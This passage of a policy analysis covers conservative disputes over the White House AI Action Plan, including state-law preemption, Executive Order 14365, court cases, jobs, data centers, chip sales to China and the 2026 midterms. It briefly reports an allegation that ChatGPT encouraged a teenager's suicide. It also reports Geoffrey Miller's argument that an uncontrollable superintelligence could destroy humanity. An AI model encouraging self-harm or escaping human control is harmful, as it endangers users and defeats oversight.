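The first proposal conflicts directly with the plan, which calls for the United States to become a leading manufacturer of self-driving cars. On data, the plan does not mention copyright, and Trump sided with the AI companies at its launch. The White House wants to test frontier models, but only in cooperation with their developers. It would study job losses without requiring employers to report them.

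### Whether automation helps American workers

The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* is a reply from within the populist right to Hawley and others. It dismisses transhumanism as "a fringe notion" that Hawley needs as a villain to sell policies that favor unions. The better part of the reply is its argument that the country would need fewer migrants if robots picked fruit and AI wrote the code that companies now give to foreign workers on H-1B visas. It says limits on automation would therefore help employers who want cheap foreign labor, as well as China, which would not limit its own automation.

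This is close to what Vance told technology investors in March, and it should appeal to national conservatives because it promises both industry and limits on immigration. But software that can replace a foreign programmer can also replace an American one. Stokes, who thinks AI executives exaggerate job losses partly to impress investors, says his own company no longer hires programmers below one of the most senior ranks. He says AI tools do the work of whole teams of junior programmers, and he has no time to train beginners. He does not know where the next generation of senior programmers will come from.

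Michael Toscano, who runs a family technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, came closer than Hawley to addressing the plan. In his NatCon speech, he attacked the government's reasons for speeding up AI, which he summarized as beating China and growing the economy. He said this amounted to asking Americans to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". He urged conservatives to learn from labor unions, which have long bargained over new machines. The plan's promise of a "worker-first" agenda partly addresses his concern, but its measures consist of research and retraining and give workers no say in what their employers automate.

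### Bovard on human dignity

Rachel Bovard made the religious argument in the conference's opening speech. She is a vice president of the Conservative Partnership Institute, which trains and supports conservative staff in Washington, and sits on the board of the foundation that runs NatCon. Like Hawley, she spoke about transhumanism and AI in general. According to WORLD, she said that conservatism is about human dignity, so there can be "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". She traced transhumanism back to the serpent in Genesis, who promises Adam and Eve that they will be "as gods".

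Bovard supports developing AI but objects when it becomes a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. In the same speech she told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch", called AI a transformative tool, and said the country should stay ahead of its adversaries in developing it. Blaze Media reports that she supports its use in research, health care and transportation. She could therefore accept much of the plan, including its science programs, and still reject a chatbot sold as a friend.

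The line is hard to draw in practice, since a program that drafts a lawyer's letters both assists the lawyer and replaces some of the lawyer's craft. Still, the distinction is more specific than anything in the plan on the subject. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* promises that victory in the AI race will bring "a new era of human flourishing", without explaining what flourishing requires or which uses of AI might harm it.

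### Miller's case for a halt

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went much further on the panel "AI and the American Soul". He wanted to stop superintelligence development everywhere through treaties and strict regulation, and to make working on it shameful. He called its developers "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith".

Miller began by arguing that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, putting the chance at well over 50%. He said nobody understands how current models work inside, so nobody would know how to control a far more capable one. He supported his estimate mainly by citing warnings from prominent researchers and company heads, but many experts who take the danger seriously give much lower figures. He finds that audiences dismiss extinction as too remote, so he spent most of his time on what would happen if humanity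 survived.

That part of the speech was written for national conservatives. He compared superintelligent AIs to immigrants who would take every job, multiply without limit and never assimilate. He said husbands would no longer be breadwinners, families would live on welfare paid for by AI companies, and young people would prefer artificial partners to real ones. He also said the industry's secular engineers would build a "sand-god" to replace the God of the Bible, a reference to the sand used to make silicon chips.

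Miller also attacked the White House's reasoning that America must win a race with China, though he did not go through the plan itself. He said the two countries were racing off a cliff, because an American superintelligence would be no easier to control than a Chinese one. He argued that once both governments saw this, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban.

Whether the two governments would keep an agreement to stop depends on how sure they are that superintelligence would mean ruin. If they were certain, cheating would be pointless. But a government that thought the chance of disaster was 10% might still take the gamble, or fear that its rival would, so each would want a way to check that the other had stopped. If engineers do find a way to control such systems, it could matter a great deal who builds one first, as the White House assumes.

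Later that day, at the end of a panel called "The Need for Heroism", Miller took the microphone and confronted Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Nguyen reports that Miller told Sankar the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He described the industry's members as globalist, secular and liberal, and said they "explicitly want mass unemployment" and see humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Some AI executives have predicted mass unemployment, but that doesn't mean they want it.

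Sankar replied that the technology need not follow its makers' beliefs. That addresses the complaint about those beliefs but not Miller's other argument, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would be just as dangerous if patriotic Christians had built it.

### Children and the family

The two sides came closest on child protection. Hawley told the conference that Meta's internal documents had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. He also raised the case of a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, and whose parents are suing OpenAI. Fred Bauer, who covered the conference for UnHerd, found fairly broad agreement on age checks for pornography, schools without phones, and limits on minors' access to addictive AI companions. The American Conservative's reply to Hawley is very hostile to his ideas about automation but accepts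 protections for children.

Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, joined a panel on technology and the family with Toscano and Clare Morell, who campaigns for children's safety online. Ball told the audience that the bright future he hoped for was "fragile", and that "a tiny error" could send the country the wrong way. The plan deals with sexually explicit deepfakes and encourages schools to teach AI skills, but it has no standards for what a chatbot may say to a child. The White House could add some and keep the rest of the plan, though it might have to soften the plan's opposition to state laws slightly.

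### Corporate power

Hawley's complaint that AI strengthens "the most powerful in the world" is common in conservative journals. In First Things, a magazine of religion and public life, *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* warns of AI "gathering vastly more power into vanishingly fewer hands". *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, in The New Atlantis, concludes that Big Tech controls its coalition with social conservatives, who have been "taken for a ride". Bovard told Stokes that she did not want Peter Thiel "at the head of my coalition" because he did not share her values.

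The plan comes closest to addressing concentrated power in its support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt without depending on a large company's service. Stokes also sees open models as the best defense against such power. But they do little about the companies that own the data centers. The plan proposes no new antitrust measures, and it would review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and orders to see whether they burden AI. A critic worried mainly about monopoly would think the White House had moved in the wrong direction.

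### Support with conditions

Other conservatives liked the plan but wanted more from it. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a think tank that favors workers and industrial policy over free markets, wrote about the plan a week after its release.

In *The challenge is a lot bigger than they think*, he called the plan "an impressive document" that would need more depth to work. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which can do extraordinary good or harm. After NatCon, he argued in WORLD that conservatives could reject the industry's business model or ideology without rejecting the technology, and that politics should determine its direction.

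*How America Can Lead the AI Revolution*, published in The American Mind by the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, also addresses the plan directly. It welcomes American leadership in AI, provided the government protects work, family and "the sanctity of the human person". It credits the White House with recognizing the importance of work, but asks how people who lose their jobs to AI will get to whatever comes next. It warns that Democrats will offer displaced workers subsidies if conservatives offer them nothing.

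Wynton Hall, the social media director of the right-wing outlet Breitbart, spoke on the same panel as Miller but has been milder in public. Wilkins reports in *Trump's Biggest Fans Furious at His Embrace of AI* that when Politico asked Hall about the reaction to Trump's AI policy, he named child safety, mental health and transhumanism as real concerns among conservatives. He did not call for abandoning the plan.

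Bauer, who wanted the movement to keep both its camps, compared careless enthusiasm for technology to Icarus, who flew too close to the sun.

### What the critics proposed instead

Apart from Miller's proposed global halt, the critics' proposals mostly add rules to the plan's program of growth. Toscano wanted the administration to set up formal talks between the technology industry and the people defending families and workers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by Trump allies, argues in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* that companies' incentives make them poor guardians of human flourishing. It recommends age verification, parental oversight of AI companions, and antitrust action against companies whose algorithms collude.

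Hawley turned parts of his speech into bills, each with Democratic co-sponsors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The plan's testing center has no such power. Bannon was one of more than 60 Trump allies who urged the president in May 2026 to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

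The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. Age checks would also burden adults, who would have to prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot and trust the company with the proof.

In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI every quarter to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. These reports would give the plan's research hub better figures than existing surveys can, although employers would have to judge for themselves whether AI had caused a layoff. None of the three bills would reserve driving or any other job for humans.

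## The main disputes and what events have shown

### State laws: the moratorium and the broadband money

The dispute over state AI laws predates the Action Plan and has gone further than any other. The White House and much of the industry want one national rulebook, because developers would otherwise have to follow up to 50 sets of rules. Populists and national conservatives mostly want to let the states act while Congress does so little. Many suspect a single national standard would be very weak in practice.

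On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. By then the moratorium had become a condition on federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which gives states about $42 billion to extend internet access. In the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, accused him of holding that money "hostage". Cruz said that only states seeking part of a new $500 million fund would have to pause their laws. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, took this as a sign that the bill would affect every state.

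Three weeks later, the Action Plan made a narrower proposal, that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related grants. Trump went further in his speech the same day, calling for a federal standard that would override all the states. Attempts to add preemption to later must-pass bills also failed, and in December he turned to an executive order.

### How Executive Order 14365 works

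Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general had to create a task force to sue states. Pam Bondi did so on January 9, 2026, and wrote that its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws at odds with federal policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).
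- The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a review of state AI laws and refer the "onerous" ones to the task force.
- States with such laws would lose their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its internet connections. ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding* notes the qualifier "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
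- Other agencies had to see whether they could give discretionary grants only to states that pass no conflicting AI law, or that agree not to enforce one while they have the money.
- David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The plan called for agencies to limit funding only where a state's rules might make that funding less effective, but under the order, a state could lose broadband money over a law about hiring software. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to relate to the purpose of the money, and Trump seems to have anticipated the problem. He told the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband networks and the AI applications that depend on them.

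The order's exemptions limit the draft bill but not the lawsuits or the funding conditions. In the text published by the Federal Register, Trump tells Sacks and Kratsios not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchases and use of AI. The White House separately said it would not target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but that promise is not a term of the order.

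Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who wanted AI rules in his own state, had argued that only Congress can preempt state laws and that stripping states of the power to regulate AI would be a subsidy to Big Tech. Hawley had already told NatCon that even Congress should not stop states from acting first. Steve Bannon complained mainly about who influenced the president. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that the White House's technology policy office was "basically captive to the tech 'Broligarchs'".

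Another critic, Joe Allen, who wrote a book against transhumanism, gave the White House its best argument when he told Mitchell that states can "throw sand in the gears" and should impede AI companies as much as possible. Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so one large state could slow AI across the country. But Allen also wanted states to protect children from chatbots that encourage suicide, and a law written for that purpose need not slow anything else.

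### What the courts have done

In the order, Trump had singled out a 2024 Colorado law that would have made companies manage the risk that AI discriminates in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. The department argued that companies can prevent unintentional differences between groups only by taking race and sex into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also attacked an exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Sacks wrote on X that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to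 Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

No judge has decided whether that argument is right. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27 after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when software helps decide something important about them, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

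The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, though the state had already delayed the old law under pressure from industry. The equal protection argument is also of little use against other kinds of AI law. California, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and neither duty involves race or sex.

A Minnesota case tested the White House's promise about consumers and children. Minnesota banned "nudification" software, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The filing was in some tension with the White House's praise, five months earlier,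 for a federal law against sexual deepfakes, though a law with a good purpose can still restrict too much speech.

On September 4, the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed. It also failed to win an injunction against a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and that dispute has reached a federal appeals court.

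States have meanwhile kept trying to regulate AI. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, although they have mostly given up on broad anti-bias laws. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

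### The money and Congress

By mid-June 2026, ABC News had found no sign that the White House had withheld money from a state over an AI law, but about $20 billion in BEAD funds was still on hold. Arielle Roth, the official in charge, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting at the end of September to hear how they could use all of the money. New Mexico alone was waiting for $293 million, about 43% of its total.

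The delay affected states generally, so it is not in itself evidence of punishment. But a threat can influence states even if no one carries it out. Josh Fleig, an economic development official in Louisiana, said Washington had warned states "not to pass a bunch of restrictive AI laws", according to BIZ Magazine. The number of new bills suggests that the warning had less effect on most legislatures.

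In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked for preemption of state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", along with protections for children. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) describes the preemption as modest by the administration's earlier standards and quick action as extremely unlikely.

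In June, two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not regulate "the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senior members of both parties attacked the draft. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed a different federal rulebook, with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She said that technology companies contacted her "every single day" to object. By late October, Congress still had not passed a law preempting state AI rules.

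A ruling on whether the Commerce Department can withhold broadband money from a state over an unrelated AI law would settle part of the legal question. The economic question is harder to settle because neither side has offered much evidence of what it costs a developer to follow several states' laws at once, or of useful products that companies have kept off the market because of those laws.

### Jobs

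The two camps disagree about whether AI will mostly help workers or replace them, and about how long the government should wait to find out. The Labor Department acted on part of the plan in August 2025, when it encouraged states to spend existing federal training money on AI skills. This fell short of the rapid retraining the plan envisaged for people who had already lost their jobs. It is unclear how much progress the department has made on the research hub. In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to expand federal studies of "task-level workforce realignment", which suggests it thought the existing work was not enough.

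Studying tasks makes sense because AI can take over half of a clerk's work long before anyone eliminates the job. Ordinary employment statistics would not show that change. They also would not show that a company had stopped hiring beginners, since nobody is laid off.

The best-known evidence of displacement concerns those beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces what people learn in school more easily than what they learn on the job. But AI may not explain all of the decline, because technology companies had hired too many people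 during the pandemic and interest rates had risen.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call center jobs worldwide had fallen 5.3% from their December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots. Yet the industry's association in the Philippines says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Neither figure is much help in predicting what American workers will face over the next five years, and the decline so far is much smaller than the losses Hawley warned about.

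Bannon told Mitchell that fear of losing jobs to AI was already "a major reason" for Trump's falling support among Gen Z, whose approval of him had dropped 42 points in a year. He may be right, but the drop alone does not show what caused it.

Better evidence would come from comparing hiring at companies that adopt AI with hiring at similar companies that do not, and from tracking the people who leave. The quarterly layoff reports proposed in Hawley and Mark Warner's bill would help track those people, but would do little to count the jobs that companies never advertise.

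### Data centers

The White House and local opponents of data centers disagree about who will pay for them. The White House says that new power plants will supply the data centers and can sell their surplus to everyone else. Local opponents expect higher bills, less water and more noise in exchange for few permanent jobs.

The clearest price evidence comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and customers eventually cover the cost. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, $270 for the following year and $329 for the year after that. PJM announced the $329 result on July 22, 2025, the day before the White House published the plan. The price reached $333 in an auction that December.

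PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the cost of the last three auctions, almost half the total, to data centers. Part of that demand was only a forecast, so households could end up paying to supply data centers that nobody builds. However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. That effect depends on spare grid capacity, which PJM was running short of.

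Local opposition was already strong when Trump signed his data center order. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such opposition, counted $98 billion in projects that opponents helped block or delay between late March and June 2025. By one tally, 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centers in November 2026 went against the industry.

That record is remarkable, even though such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are well organized. By then the White House had partly conceded. In December Trump had told Sacks and Kratsios to leave state rules on data center infrastructure mostly alone, and the White House's March framework would protect the states' traditional power over zoning. Greene's side has therefore done better on the local right to refuse a data center than on any other issue.

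To settle the argument over electricity bills, regulators would need to compare places where data centers pay for their own power plants and grid connections with places where all customers share the cost. If bills rise just as fast in both, data centers are probably not the main cause.

### Chip sales to China

The Action Plan calls denying adversaries advanced computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The administration's later decisions were less strict than that language suggests.

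Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier export limits. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July, shortly before the plan came out. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share.

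The Commerce Department wrote the new policy into its rules in January 2026. It would consider applications case by case. Sellers would have to submit the exports for testing in the United States and show that American buyers had enough chips. China's total purchases of a chip could not exceed half of what Americans bought.

Trump defended the December decision by saying that it would support American jobs and that Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. Sacks argued that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them, and that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will lose customers. The plan had used this argument to support selling to allies, and the administration was now applying it to China.

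Hawley and Bannon both objected, and their position on this subject was closer to the plan's text than the White House's was. Mitchell reported that Hawley argued the United States can beat China only by limiting China's use of American technology. Hawley had introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. Bannon said the "Broligarchs" were telling Washington that it could sell China a complete AI system without risk.

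The strength of Sacks's argument depends largely on whether American chips replace Huawei's in China or add to them. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's exports give China more computing power. His argument is stronger if Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and leave Huawei's unsold. Sales figures for both companies would show which is happening, though smuggling makes any count incomplete.

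### The conservative campaigns of 2026

Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI products for children, told Mitchell in January that populists, pro-family conservatives and China hawks had allied against the people who want AI to move faster. He claimed that the three groups made up at least 80% of Trump's base but offered no poll to support this. Bannon thought the other side was still by far the stronger "on paper", because it had the White House technology office, Musk and Sacks.

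The alliance's demands became more specific in May, when Bannon and other Trump allies sent the president a letter from the group Humans First. The activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser signed it along with more than 50 other conservatives. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI before its release, according to SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. The dangers they listed included help with designing bioweapons and breaking into critical infrastructure. Officials who supported testing had not supported letting the government block releases, and conservatives who distrust federal agencies might well share their doubts.

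On September 15, Bannon spoke from the same stage as Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont socialist, at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the event. Both men wanted stronger safeguards and less power for technology companies, but they disagreed about China. Sanders called for a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American industry from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). It is hard to see how Washington could do both, since a treaty would need China's cooperation and probably inspections.

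### Trump's change of tone and the midterms

Trump's view of whether AI's risks were real changed much more than his view of what the government should do about them. The day before the summit, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

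His party lost both houses of Congress between the first statement and the last. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, children's chatbots and electricity bills. The newsletter Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. One industry group, Leading the Future, had started with $100 million and backing from Andreessen Horowitz.

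Still, AI probably decided few races. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was "rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail", and Transformer found little sign that it swung votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. A candidate with pro-safety money who won in a Democratic wave might have won without the money. The data center measures are better evidence of what voters think, because people voted on the subject directly, but a voter can oppose a nearby data center and have no view on superintelligence.

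The new Congress meets in January 2027. Smith thinks it could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
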